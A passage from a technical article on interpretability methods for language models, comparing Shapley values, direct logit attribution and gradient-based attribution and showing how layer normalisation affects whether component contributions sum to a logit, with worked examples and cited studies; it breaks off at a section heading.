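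The bandit rule also differed in that it stopped sampling a head once the lower end of its confidence interval was above 0, since that head was probably harmless. Held and Yang then removed the heads whose whole interval lay below 0. Their version of the error bound contains a term of about 10/t, where t is the number of samples, so a head that lowers accuracy by one percentage point needs at least 1,000 samples before it can be classified as harmful. The calculation took several days on one GPU and required about 100 times as much computation as a gradient-based method.

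On the sentence task, removing between 4 and 9 heads per language raised test accuracy by an average of 1.59 points across 15 languages. Removing heads at random usually lowered it. One head had a positive value for Swahili and a negative value for the other 14 languages. On the part-of-speech task, accuracy improved in 6 of 13 languages, and in the other 7 no head had a negative value. The largest gain was in Chinese, from 50.2% to 62.6% with 18 heads removed. Removing 18 heads at random raised accuracy to 55.3%, so some of that gain did not depend on which heads were removed.

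A ranking of heads can prune well without being close to the true values, which complicates the case for Shapley values. Held and Yang also removed heads one at a time in order of value, using both their truncated estimates and plain sampling. Only plain sampling converges to the true Shapley value, but its ranking was worse by 1.6 points of accuracy averaged over all levels of pruning, and by 15.1 points when the model was down to 44% of its size. The plain estimates may still have been too noisy, or contributions to a mostly intact network may be a better guide to pruning.

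Fekete and Bjerva (2024), in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, used the same procedure to study grammar. The players were the 144 heads in each of two models, BERT and RoBERTa, and they again multiplied an absent head's output by zero. They trained a small add-on so that each model could tell which of two sentences was grammatical. The payoff was accuracy on 100 sentence pairs, such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself", that tested one grammatical construction. This gave each head a value for each of 67 constructions.

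Grouping the constructions into 10 clusters by their head values often put related constructions together. One cluster, for example, consisted mostly of rules about where words like "ever" can appear. Removing the 10 highest-valued heads for a construction, 7% of the total, greatly affected accuracy.

The sampling rule is poorly suited to the clustering, though. Sampling of a head stopped as soon as its confidence interval excluded 0, which shows whether the value is positive or negative, but the margin of error can still be almost as large as the value itself. The clustering compares the sizes of values across constructions, so it is sensitive to this error. It is somewhat reassuring that the clusters make linguistic sense, since pure noise would be unlikely to group related constructions.

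All these payoffs are accuracies, so the Shapley values decompose a test score rather than the model's output on a prompt. By additivity, a head's share of the accuracy is the average, over examples, of its share of a payoff that is 1 when the model answers correctly and 0 when it doesn't. A head gets no credit if it changes the logits but never changes an answer, whichever other heads are present.

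### Other games from 2026

More recent work has used Shapley values with different players and payoffs. *All for 1-Bit* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses them to compress language models to about one bit per weight. The method replaces each weight matrix with a product of two matrices whose entries are all +1 or −1, along with scaling factors. The inner dimension of the product determines how much detail it can keep. The method must divide a fixed storage budget among the layers.

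The players in this game are the layers, and the payoff is the whole model's average loss per token on sample text. An "absent" layer still runs, but with a smaller inner dimension. The shares therefore divide the extra loss from shrinking every layer, and a layer with a larger share gets more storage. Zhao and colleagues found that the results stopped improving after about 60 sampled orders. They tested Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, so 60 orders take roughly 2,200 evaluations instead of 69 billion.

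In a test on LLaMA-3.2-3B, dividing the storage budget among layers according to their shares lowered perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 30.47 to 25.52. Dividing each layer's budget among its parts lowered it further, to 24.21. The shares are therefore useful for allocating storage, but as with pruning, many other sets of numbers might have led to a similar allocation.

The division within layers isn't strictly a Shapley value. Its payoff is the distortion of the layer's output as parts are compressed one by one. Compressing another part sometimes reduces the distortion because errors cancel, but Zhao and colleagues record any such decrease as no change. The recorded distortion for a set of parts then depends on the order of compression, so there is no fixed v(S) for the axioms to apply to. Recording decreases as no change also excludes negative shares like B's −0.2.

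Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, avoided sampling altogether by using only three players. An attention head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each position it can attend to. The match between query and key sets the attention weights. The head then moves a third vector, the value, from the positions it attends to. Query, key and value are the players, and each head is a separate game with 2³ = 8 sets. If S_C is the payoff with the players in C present, the query's share is

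φ_Q = ⅓(S_Q − S_∅) + ⅙(S_QK − S_K) + ⅙(S_QV − S_V) + ⅓(S_QKV − S_KV)

and the other two formulas follow the same pattern. An absent player takes its activations from a different prompt, for instance one about the capital of Italy instead of France. The payoff is how far the head's output points in the direction that separates the two answers, "Paris" and "Rome". The three shares thus sum exactly to S_QKV − S_∅, but this is a quantity inside one head. The game leaves out later layers and normalisation.

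Saurez and colleagues applied the three-way split to GPT-2 Small on prompts such as "After Mary and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a bottle to", where the answer is "Mary". Heads that earlier research had found to copy the right name to the output depended mostly on their queries. Heads that steer the copying heads away from the wrong name depended mostly on their keys. This agreement between the shares and the heads' known roles is encouraging. Saurez and colleagues also used the shares as weights when tracing connections between components, and the resulting circuits performed about as well as those from gradient-based methods. However, that result tests the whole procedure, not the three-way split on its own.

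Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, scored the heads of TinyLlama, which has 22 layers of 32 heads. He ran 500 maths problems through the model and recorded which token each head attended to most at each position. The payoff of a set of heads in one layer is the joint entropy of their records, which measures how much the records, taken together, vary across the problems. To compute the scores, he left absent heads out of the entropy calculation but did not ablate anything in the model, so the scores do not divide any output of the model.

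To avoid going through all 2³² sets in each layer, he kept only single heads and pairs:

φᵢ = Hᵢ + ½ Σⱼ (Hᵢ + Hⱼ − Hᵢⱼ)

where Hᵢ is the entropy of head i and Hᵢⱼ is the joint entropy of a pair. The term in brackets has the wrong sign. According to Bouchaffra's own general formula, the interaction of a pair is Hᵢⱼ − Hᵢ − Hⱼ. Suppose a layer has two heads that always attend to the same tokens, each with entropy H. Their joint entropy is also H, so each should get H/2. The published formula gives each of them 1.5H, so duplication raises a head's score when it should lower it.

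The entropy estimates also have a flaw. For the first layer of BERT, the estimated overlap between heads was about 6.215 for almost every pair, which is the natural logarithm of 500, the number of problems. The formula returns this number whenever every problem produces a different record for each head, whether or not the heads have anything in common. Distinguishing real overlap from this effect would require a larger sample.

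For TinyLlama, the highest scores were in layers 8 to 16. Bouchaffra tested pruning on GPT-2 instead. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of heads raised perplexity from 28.4 to 33.4, while removing the same share at random raised it to about 38.0. When he removed 12% or less, random removal sometimes did better. The scores may have some practical value, but the TinyLlama scores can't be used as shares.

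Some studies report SHAP values for attention heads without treating the heads as players in a game. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, measured how widely each head in a language model spreads its attention. They fed these measurements to a separate classifier that predicts whether the model's answer is correct, and computed SHAP values for the classifier. The values were largest for heads in the middle layers.

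These values explain the classifier, not the language model. A head can be a good indicator of mistakes without causing them, and it would then get a large SHAP value even if ablating it changed none of the model's answers. A head that the model needs gets 0 if the classifier doesn't use it. Ostmeier and colleagues used a type of classifier that tends not to use many of its inputs, so we can infer little from a value of 0 about what a head does in the model.

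### How stable are the values?

Shapley values can be unstable because of random sampling error or because they depend on how the researcher defines a component's absence. There is fairly good evidence that the values' rankings and signs are stable despite sampling error. The two algorithms matched closely on SqueezeNet, and Held and Yang found the same set of harmful heads in three separate runs. Their head values also correlated strongly across all languages except Swahili, which would be unlikely if the values were mostly noise. These results don't establish how large an individual head's share is.

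Shapley values depend on how absence is defined, and more sampling cannot change that, because each definition creates a different game with its own exact values. In the earlier case where B always writes (0, 4) and A writes (3, 0) or (−3, 0) equally often, zero and mean ablation gave different values for an input where A writes (3, 0). Resample ablation can give a third set. If the replacement comes from an input where A writes (−3, 0), the logit is −0.6 with both components absent, and A gets credit for the whole rise from there to 0.6.

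| Replacement for an absent component | v(∅) | A's value | B's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Average output | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Output on an input where A writes (−3, 0) | −0.6 | 1.2 | 0 |

A's value doubles from the second row to the third, although the network and the prompt are the same. Averaging over many resampled replacement inputs would bring A's value back to 0.6 in this example, because half of the replacements would leave A's output unchanged and contribute 0.

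Rushing and Nanda's results for Pythia-160M showed that the choice of replacement matters in a real network even when only one head is removed. A Shapley value averages over many ablations, most of which remove many components at once, and there is no reason to expect the differences between replacements to cancel out.

The choice of payoff can matter just as much. Ghorbani and Zou computed a second set of Shapley values for Inception-v3, using a payoff that measured how easily small, deliberate changes to an image could fool the network. These values had a rank correlation of only 0.3 with the original ones, which used accuracy as the payoff.

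## How does direct logit attribution split a logit into a sum?

Direct logit attribution (DLA) requires only one ordinary run of the network, with no ablations or sampling. It credits each component with what its output adds to the logit, using the normalisation scale from that run. Chughtai and colleagues describe it as an extension of the logit lens, a 2020 technique that converts the residual stream partway through a network directly into logits, skipping the remaining layers. DLA applies the same conversion to a single component's output. This works because the final residual stream is the sum of all the components' outputs, as Elhage and colleagues emphasised in 2021.

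### Deriving the sum

Let c stand for any of the vectors that add up to the final stream x: the embedding, a head's output or an MLP block's output. Let s be the normalisation scale, which is √(σ² + ε) for LayerNorm and RMS(x) for RMSNorm. With LayerNorm, the logit of token t is

zₜ = uₜ · [γ ⊙ (x − μ) / s + β] + bₜ

where uₜ is the token's output direction and bₜ is a constant that some models add. We can centre each c separately, multiply it by γ, take the dot product with uₜ and add up the results afterwards, and the total stays the same. Division by s also works term by term, provided that every term uses the s of the full stream. So

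zₜ = Σ_c (wₜ · c) / s + (uₜ · β + bₜ)

where wₜ is γ ⊙ uₜ minus its own average, which has the same effect as centring each c. RMSNorm has no centring and no β, so there wₜ is simply g ⊙ uₜ. The term (wₜ · c) / s is the DLA of component c. The bracket at the end holds the bias terms, which belong to no component.

This equation is exact for the run that produced s, even if the network is untrained and has random weights, so completeness is no more informative here than for Shapley values.

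The step through LayerNorm is the least obvious one. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, wrote it out as a "distributive law". If y is a sum of vectors yⱼ, then

LayerNorm(y) = Σⱼ g_y(yⱼ) + β, where g_y(yⱼ) = γ ⊙ (yⱼ − mean(yⱼ)) / s(y)

An ordinary distributive law applies the same function to every part, whatever the other parts are. Here the function depends on the whole sum, as the subscript in g_y indicates.

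Kobayashi and colleagues used the law to measure how much an attention block in BERT draws on other tokens, as opposed to preserving the token it is working on. The share from other tokens was 97% when measured by attention weights alone, 22.3% when they compared the lengths of the actual vectors and included the residual stream, and 18.8% when they also included LayerNorm. LayerNorm's centring and γ must have caused the last drop, because its scale divides both parts by the same number.

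The bias terms can be large. Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, split BERT's output vectors into terms for the input, the attention blocks, the MLP blocks and the biases. The four terms summed to the real vectors to within 10⁻⁷, and the biases made up as much as 23% of the output. A list of contributions that leaves out the biases may therefore not sum to the logit. Mickus and colleagues also warn that the terms are not independent, since the scales depend on the outputs of earlier layers.

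### Splitting heads and MLP blocks further

A head's output at position i is Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ M, where xⱼ is the head's input from position j. Its DLA is therefore a sum with one term per source token:

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (wₜ · xⱼM) / s

An MLP block's output is a sum over neurons, so its DLA splits the same way. Neuron k contributes hₖ (wₜ · oₖ) / s, where hₖ is its activation and oₖ is its output vector.

Chughtai and colleagues used the split by source token to classify the heads of Pythia-2.8B. They called a head a subject head if its average DLA from the subject of the prompt ("The Colosseum") was more than ten times its average DLA from the relation ("is in the country of"). Relation heads had the opposite ratio, and mixed heads fell in between. Without the split, a mixed head would look like one mechanism instead of two. Subject heads respond to the subject even when it doesn't help, and one of them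 raised the score of "basketball" on the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of".

Attributing a head's output to source tokens is less clear-cut than this suggests, because by the time a head reads the word "country", earlier layers may have copied information about the Colosseum to that position. Chughtai and colleagues found signs of this in mixed heads, where the relation tokens often favoured the correct answer over other answers of the same kind.

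In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) used the same split to make models follow their system prompt when a user's message contradicts it. For each head, they calculated the DLA for the token the model was about to output, and compared the system prompt's contribution with the user message's. Where the user's message contributed more, they enlarged the head's value vectors at the system prompt's tokens and shrank those at the user's. In one test with Llama-3.1-8B, the share of answers that followed the system prompt rose from 6.8% to 83.5%.

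Zeng and colleagues left layer normalisation out of their formula. Omitting its scaling factor matters little here, because that factor would divide both sides of each comparison by the same number. The large gain shows that the edits work, but it is weak evidence that the DLA values are the right size, because editing a head's values also changes what later layers compute.

### DLA is the Shapley value of an additive game

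In the A and B example, the scale is 5 and the first token's output direction is (1, 0). A writes (3, 0), so its DLA is 3/5 = 0.6. B writes (0, 4), so its DLA is 0. For the second token, whose direction is (0, 1), A gets 0 and B gets 0.8. The first logit minus the second is −0.2, which DLA splits into 0.6 for A and −0.8 for B. The Shapley values for the same difference were 0.9 for A and −1.1 for B.

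The two methods are more closely related than these numbers suggest. Take the components as players and define the payoff of a set S as

v(S) = (uₜ · β + bₜ) + Σ (wₜ · c) / s, summed over the components c in S

where every output c and the scale s keep their values from the ordinary run. Absence in this game means only that a component's vector is missing from the final sum. Later components do not react, and the divisor does not change.

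Adding component i to any set changes the payoff by (wₜ · cᵢ) / s. The game is therefore additive, and the Shapley value of component i equals its DLA. The payoff of the full set is the real logit, and the payoff of the empty set, v(∅), consists of the bias terms.

| Components present | Logit with scale recomputed | Payoff with scale frozen at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 0.6 |
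| B only | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Shapley values | A 0.8, B −0.2 | A 0.6, B 0 |

DLA and the earlier Shapley split apply the same rule to different games, which differ only in the payoff for A alone. The Shapley split uses the logit that the stream (3, 0) would produce, while DLA uses 3/5, even though no network would divide (3, 0) by 5.

The game is additive by construction, as it was for attention flow, so this proof does not show that DLA is a fair division. DLA does have the advantage over attention flow that its total is a logit the model computed. The proof is useful mainly because it shows that the disagreement is about the payoff. Someone who prefers 0.8 to 0.6 accepts Shapley's axioms but thinks the payoff should include the change in scale.

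Additivity also means that the attributions don't depend on how we group components. If we count B as two components that write (0, 2) each, both get 0 and A still gets 0.6, whereas in the first game A's share rose to about 0.811. A layer's DLA is always the sum of its heads' DLAs.

Each component's share still depends on the choice of baseline. Ordinary DLA compares each output with a vector of zeros. If an absent component contributes its average output instead of zeros, component i's share is wₜ · (cᵢ − c̄ᵢ) / s, where c̄ᵢ is that average. For example, if A wrote (2, 0) on average, its share would fall from 0.6 to 0.2, and the other 0.4 would become part of v(∅).

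### Accounting for a whole answer

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, applied DLA to a task in which a language model has to learn arbitrary labels from its prompt. Each line before the last pairs a sentence with a label, for instance "foo" after every compliment and "bar" after every complaint. The last line is a new sentence for the model to label. Gao and Gao scored the model by its margin, the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other one. When both labels are single tokens, this is the logit difference. They used natural logarithms, so the margin is in nats, and a margin of 2 nats means that the model assigns the correct label about seven times the probability of the other.

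For models with RMSNorm, their proposition states that

margin = (w · e + Σᵢ w · aᵢ + Σₗ w · mₗ) / ρ

where e is the embedding, aᵢ are the head outputs, mₗ are the MLP outputs and ρ is the RMS of the final stream. The vector w is the difference between the two labels' output directions, multiplied by the learned gain. When Gao and Gao recorded every component and computed the right-hand side, it differed from the model's own margin by 0.045 nats on average in Qwen3-4B and 0.048 in SmolLM3-3B. Since the equation is an identity, these errors probably come from rounding (they ran the models with 16-bit numbers). The check therefore tests the code and not a hypothesis about the model, as they acknowledge.

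They then replaced the last sentence with one from the other class, which changed the correct label, and recorded how each contribution moved. The table shows the results for Qwen on prompts with twelve examples. The row for everything else is the total minus the other rows.

| Part of the model | Margin (nats) | Change after the switch (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, layers 30–35 | +0.66 | −1.12 |
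| Attention, layers 21–29 | +0.14 | −0.36 |
| Late MLP blocks | −0.11 | +0.25 |
| Everything else | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Total | +0.68 | −1.33 |

In Qwen, 14 heads carry half of this direct swing and 46 carry 80% of it. In SmolLM3, 8 heads carry half and 45 carry 80%. Qwen3-4B has 1,152 heads and SmolLM3 has 576, so a small fraction of the heads writes most of the swing, though that fraction still includes dozens of heads. Some terms have the opposite sign, so the percentages for the other terms can add up to more than 100%. In Qwen, the two attention bands add up to 111% of the swing, and the late MLP blocks cancel part of it.

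No single head in Qwen directly contributed more than 0.2 nats to the answer, so a margin of 1.3 nats would take at least seven heads. Gao and Gao found large groups of heads doing the same job, and they explained this by the fact that a single head's output distinguishes the two classes but is too weak to decide the answer.

They also used the direct contributions to predict the effect of an ablation. They predicted that removing the seven late heads that moved the answer most would lower the margin by 0.3 to 0.5 nats. It fell by only 0.16 nats, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.56 to a rise of 0.24. They count this as weak support.

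### The scale cancels from the shares

Every term in the margin has the same divisor, so a component's fraction of the margin is

(w · cᵢ / ρ) / (Σⱼ w · cⱼ / ρ) = (w · cᵢ) / (Σⱼ w · cⱼ)

and ρ has disappeared. If a head writes 30% of the margin on some prompt, it writes 30% of it whatever the scale is. In the A and B example, the contributions to the logit difference are 3/s and −4/s. A scale of 50 would shrink them from 0.6 and −0.8 to 0.06 and −0.08, but A's would still be three quarters the size of B's and of the opposite sign.

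The frozen scale therefore does not affect how components rank on one prompt or how two heads' contributions to the same margin compare. It still matters when estimating how much the margin would change if a component were missing.

The cancellation also requires a single run. The swing in Gao and Gao's experiment is the difference between margins from two runs, each with its own ρ, so a head's share of the swing depends on the scales. A head's share of an average over prompts also depends on them, because prompts with a small scale count for more. For a single logit, the bias terms outside the normalisation have to be subtracted first, because the model doesn't divide them by the scale.

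Fractions can also be misleading when large terms nearly cancel. A and B contribute 0.6 and −0.8 to a logit difference of −0.2, so A's fraction is −300% and B's is 400%. Reporting the contributions in logits avoids this.

### Credit goes to the last writer

DLA credits the component that wrote a vector into the final stream, regardless of where that component got its information. Suppose A copied its (3, 0) from what an earlier component P wrote at another position in the text. DLA still credits A with 0.6. P has no term in the sum, which covers only what components wrote at the final position.

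In Gao and Gao's account, about twenty heads in the middle layers read each example sentence and store its class at the label that follows. Heads in layers 21–29 then find labels whose stored class matches the new sentence and copy them to the final position. Heads in layers 30–35 turn the result into logits. DLA gives the first group no credit for storing the classes, because it stored them at the labels' positions rather than the final one.

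Direct logit attribution assigns the heads in layers 21–29 0.36 of the 1.33-nat swing, or 27%, counting only what they add directly to the margin. Gao and Gao also replaced these layers' attention outputs in the original run with those from the run on the other sentence, then recomputed the later layers. This moved the margin by 1.10 nats, or 83% of the swing, which includes the effect of these outputs on later layers.

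How much DLA misses varies between models. Gao and Gao replaced the outputs of twenty of the copying heads while preventing later heads and MLP blocks from responding. In Qwen and SmolLM3, about a third of the effect remained, so the other two thirds had passed through later components. In Llama-3.2-3B, all of the effect remained.

### Passing the credit upstream

The sum generally can't be continued backwards from the last component that wrote to the stream to whatever supplied its input. In a LessWrong discussion of *The residual expansion*, a commenter objected to writing a network's output as a sum over all paths through it. Any point in the stream is a sum of earlier outputs, but heads and MLP blocks are non-linear, so a block's output for a sum of vectors is generally not the sum of its outputs for each vector separately.

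Tracing methods deal with this by freezing more of the network than the final scale. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024) does this for a small transformer trained on the board game Othello. It holds attention weights constant when tracing what heads move, treats LayerNorm as linear, and fixes how far each neuron is switched on. Suppose a neuron outputs its input when that is positive and 0 otherwise. If two earlier components supply 2 and −1, the neuron outputs 1. With the neuron fixed as "on", this output splits into 2 from the first component and −1 from the second.

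*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) introduces UNPACK, a method that starts from DLA and applies two steps. The first step divides an attention head's credit among its source tokens, or an MLP block's credit among its neurons. At the output, this is the finer split described above, with one adjustment for cancelling terms. The second step passes each share back to the earlier components that supplied the input. A neuron's credit is divided in proportion to what each component added to the neuron's input, while a head's credit goes to the components behind its queries, its keys and its values. The two steps repeat until all the credit reaches the embeddings.

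Proportional division becomes unstable when positive and negative parts nearly cancel. If the parts are 5 and −4, their shares are 500% and −400%, and repeating this over many layers would produce enormous numbers. UNPACK therefore does not let the divisor fall below 80% of the sum of the absolute values:

divisor = sign(Σ r) · max(|Σ r|, 0.8 · Σ |r|)

For the neuron with inputs of 2 and −1, the divisor becomes 2.4 instead of 1. One unit of credit is then split into about 0.83 and −0.42, which sum to about 0.42, so more than half of the net credit is lost. Chen and colleagues state that the total is conserved only up to this adjustment. The traced credit is therefore not complete, unlike the DLA it starts from. One also cannot add up the credits of components at different depths, since a head and the component that fed it may both hold the same credit at different stages of the trace.

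Another choice is to always give queries, keys and values a third each. This is hard to reconcile with the unequal shares Saurez and colleagues measured. Chen and colleagues report that their results are stable under the alternative settings they tried.

Chen and colleagues compared UNPACK with earlier ablation experiments on the "Mary" and "Bob" task in GPT-2 Small, which had shown that the steering heads act on the queries of the name-copying heads. When they started the trace at the copying heads and followed the queries, the steering heads appeared in every trace, with a median rank of 1 among the earlier heads. When they followed the keys, the steering heads appeared in only 48% of traces, with a median rank of 10. UNPACK therefore recovered the correct connection without ablation.

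In a separate test on models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues scored how strongly each component affects later ones and compared the scores with the damage from cutting those connections. The rank correlations within layers were between 0.72 and 0.96. This is stronger evidence for the connection scores than for the credit assigned to each component, because the two are calculated with different formulas.

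Components in the first layer received a lot of credit whether or not the prompt contained the repeated name that makes the task possible, but the heads that earlier experiments had identified mostly lost credit when the repetition was removed. Chen and colleagues suggest that the first-layer components act like a constant bias, contributing much to the output without being specific to the task. They could tell the two kinds of component apart only by using matched prompts without the repetition, which some tasks don't have.

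## Does normalisation break the sum?

Normalisation does not break the sum, but a component's DLA term can differ from the direct effect of removing it, because DLA keeps the divisor fixed and removal changes it. In the A and B example, the DLA terms are 0.6 for A and 0 for B, which sum to the logit. The direct effects are 0.6 and −0.4, so they do not sum to the logit.

Only the division causes this mismatch, since the other parts of LayerNorm treat each component's output separately or add a constant. Let s be the normalisation scale of the full stream x, and s′ the scale of the stream without component c. The bias terms cancel, and the direct effect of c is

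w·x / s − w·(x − c) / s′ = w·c / s + w·(x − c) · (1/s − 1/s′)

The first term on the right is the component's DLA. The second is the change in the other components' contributions when the divisor changes. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) makes a similar split, into a direct term and a normalisation term, for changes to the stream in general. For B, the first term is 0 and the second is 3 × (1/5 − 1/3) = −0.4. For A, the second term is 0, because B writes nothing in the measured direction and so contributes 0 whatever the divisor is.

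The second term can matter even when a component barely changes the scale, because the change affects every other component's contribution to the logit. Suppose a logit is 20, a head's DLA is 0.1, and removing the head shrinks the scale by 0.5%. Dividing by the smaller scale raises the other components' total from 19.9 to 19.9/0.995 = 20. The logit stays at 20 without the head, so the head's direct effect is 0 even though its DLA is 0.1.

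Splitting the network into smaller components does not help either. If we divide A and B into 100 equal parts each, DLA still sums to 0.6, but the direct effects of A's parts sum to about 0.386 and those of B's parts to about −0.386. Their total is roughly 0.0003, which is almost none of the logit.

### Why the contributions cancel

The near-zero total follows from a property of the normalised logit z: multiplying the whole stream by any positive number leaves z unchanged. The gradient ∇z gives the rate at which z changes as the stream moves in each direction. Moving along x itself only rescales the stream, so the rate in that direction is 0, and the gradient must be orthogonal to the stream:

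x · ∇z = 0

Since x is the sum of the components' outputs, it follows that

Σ_c c · ∇z = 0

c · ∇z is the component's *gradient times input*. It estimates the effect of removing c by assuming that the logit keeps changing at its current rate as c shrinks to zero. For a small component, this estimate is close to the direct effect, which is why the 200 small direct effects nearly cancelled.

In the example, the gradient at (3, 4) is (0.128, −0.096). A gets 3 × 0.128 = 0.384, and B gets 4 × (−0.096) = −0.384.

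| Method | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLA | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Direct effect | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Gradient times input | 0.384 | −0.384 | 0 |
| Shapley value, scale recomputed | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 |

Gradient times input and DLA differ by an amount that we can write down:

c · ∇z = w·c / s − z · (c·x) / |x|²

The fraction (c·x)/|x|² is the component's share of the stream's squared length, which is 9/25 for A and 16/25 for B. Gradient times input therefore equals the component's DLA minus that share of the whole logit, 0.216 for A and 0.384 for B. The shares sum to 1, so the subtracted amounts always sum to the logit.

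A total of 0 is correct for small changes. Enlarging A's output by 1% raises the logit by about 0.0038, and enlarging B's by 1% lowers it by about the same amount. Enlarging both by 1% leaves the logit unchanged. *Continuous-Time Analysis of Adaptive Optimization and Normalization* (2024) proves the same orthogonality for a network's weights. If rescaling a weight matrix never changes the loss, the gradient is orthogonal to that matrix.

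Real measurements are consistent with the cancellation. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) tested several methods by comparing the sum of each method's contributions with the logit they were meant to explain. For gradient times input, the normalised gap averaged 1.01, about what we would expect if the contributions summed to 0. Other non-linear parts of the network could also have affected this figure. The paper's own method had a gap of 0.73, so its contributions were also far from summing to the logit.

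*READ* (2026), a paper on attribution in video models, cites the cancellation as a reason not to freeze the scale. It acknowledges that the frozen-scale sum reproduces the logit exactly, but argues that this sum does not follow the direction to which the logit is sensitive. On this view, an input that only rescales the stream should get no credit, because the logit would be the same without it.

The principle is reasonable for one component at a time, but it can't divide a logit among components. Suppose two components each write (1.5, 2), half of the stream (3, 4). Removing either one leaves the stream pointing the same way, so the logit stays at 0.6 and each has a direct effect of 0. Gradient times input also gives both of them 0. These zeros don't add up to 0.6, even though the two components write the entire stream. DLA gives them 0.3 each, and so does the Shapley value with the scale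 recomputed.

A gradient at the final stream also poorly predicts the effect of removing a large component. In the example, it correctly predicts that removing B raises the logit by about 0.4, but it estimates the effect of removing A as 0.384, when it is actually 0.6. *READ* averages the gradient along a path because it found that a block typically moves the stream by 23.8% of its length, and the first block moves it by 97%.

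### Freezing the scale as a repair

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, had described the cancellation as a failure of conservation, their term for completeness. They worked with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes an output score back through a network one layer at a time. Each layer is supposed to hand on all the relevance it receives. They proved that when gradient times input passes through LayerNorm,

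relevance handed on = ε / (σ² + ε) × relevance received

where σ² is the variance of the vector being normalised and ε is the tiny constant in the divisor. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, about one part in 100,000 gets through. Without ε, nothing would.

They found that attention heads also break conservation, by an amount that depends on how the attention scores covary with the vectors being averaged. They fixed this by treating the attention weights as constants.

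A small code change repairs the gradient for LayerNorm by treating the divisor as a constant. At the final normalisation, the gradient then becomes w/s, and gradient times input becomes w·c/s, which is the component's DLA. In the A and B example, the credits go from 0.384 and −0.384 back to 0.6 and 0. The repaired scores are complete because they describe a network whose divisor doesn't depend on its input, the same assumption that makes DLA complete.

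Ali and colleagues tested their repairs on nine datasets, including film reviews, tweets, handwritten digits and molecules. They started from an empty input, added its parts in order of relevance, and plotted the probability of the correct class. On one set of film reviews, the area under this curve was 0.847 for plain gradient times input. Freezing the attention weights raised it to 0.855, freezing the scale raised it to 0.907, and doing both raised it to 0.908. Freezing the scale alone beat freezing the attention weights alone on all nine datasets, although the difference on handwritten digits was small (0.947 against 0.942).

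Frozen scales thus seem to rank inputs better than exact gradients do. One likely reason is that building an input up from nothing involves large changes, and a gradient only describes small ones. The test uses only the order of the scores, so it can't show that the frozen-scale credits are the right amounts. Ali and colleagues did check the totals on two datasets. The repaired scores summed to nearly the network's output, and the researchers suspect that bias terms account for the rest. The plain scores tracked the output poorly, and for handwritten digits they were almost anticorrelated with it.

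### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

Baroni and colleagues instead removed the normalisation from the model. They replaced the divisor in each LayerNorm of GPT-2 with a fixed number, the average scale at the time of removal, and kept training the model so that it could adapt. Replacing all the divisors at once ruined the model, so they replaced them one by one, training the model in between, and added a penalty that kept the length of the stream similar across positions. For GPT-2 Small, the procedure took 300 training steps.

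The resulting models predict text slightly less well. The table compares their loss (average prediction error per token) with that of the original model or a version that kept LayerNorm and had the same amount of extra training, whichever did better.

| Model | Best loss with LayerNorm | Loss without LayerNorm | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.790 | 2.876 | 0.086 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.539 | 2.635 | 0.096 |
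| GPT-2 Large | 2.435 | 2.516 | 0.081 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.399 | 0.025 |

Longer training did not close the gap. These figures come from a test set that excludes sequences with certain unusual characters, such as tabs, which were missing from the training text. On the unfiltered set, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130. Three of the 10,000 texts caused this, and the median loss was close to the original model's.

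Baroni and colleagues conclude that LayerNorm cannot play a substantial role in language modelling. The small losses show only that a model can learn to do without it. The failure when all the divisors were replaced together suggests that the original weights did use it.

They then compared DLA with direct effects for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, using the logit of the correct next token in 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The average absolute difference between the two was 49.07% of the average absolute direct effect, with a 95% interval from 29.92% to 66.10%. It was 57.85% after extra training with LayerNorm still in place, and 0% without LayerNorm.

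The 0% follows from the algebra, because when the divisor is a constant, 1/s − 1/s′ is 0 and the second term of the direct effect disappears. It confirms that Baroni and colleagues removed the final LayerNorm properly, but no other outcome was possible once they had. The 49% is the empirical finding, since the size of the second term depends on the model.

Baroni and colleagues also tested whether removing LayerNorm makes attribution patching more accurate, and found that it did not. Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another and measures how the output changes. Attribution patching estimates the same change from a gradient, which is much faster but often inaccurate. Researchers had suspected that LayerNorm caused much of the inaccuracy, because the gradient vanishes when a change points along the stream. Baroni and colleagues compared the two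 methods on 480 prompts of the "Mary" and "Bob" type, patching the stream before each layer. The average improvement per layer from removing LayerNorm was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082.

The difference between the two comparisons makes sense. Only the final normalisation lies between a component's direct contribution and the logits, so DLA is exact if that normalisation divides by a constant. A change to the stream in an early layer also passes through the later attention and MLP blocks, which are non-linear even with constant divisors.

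DLA is exact for models without LayerNorm, but its results may not hold for the original models, because training changed how the models work. In ordinary GPT-2 Medium, the stream at the first token grows to a length of about 3,600, far above other positions, while without LayerNorm it stays between about 300 and 500. The proportion of heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention also fell, from 55.3% to 45.3%.

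### What the 49% measures

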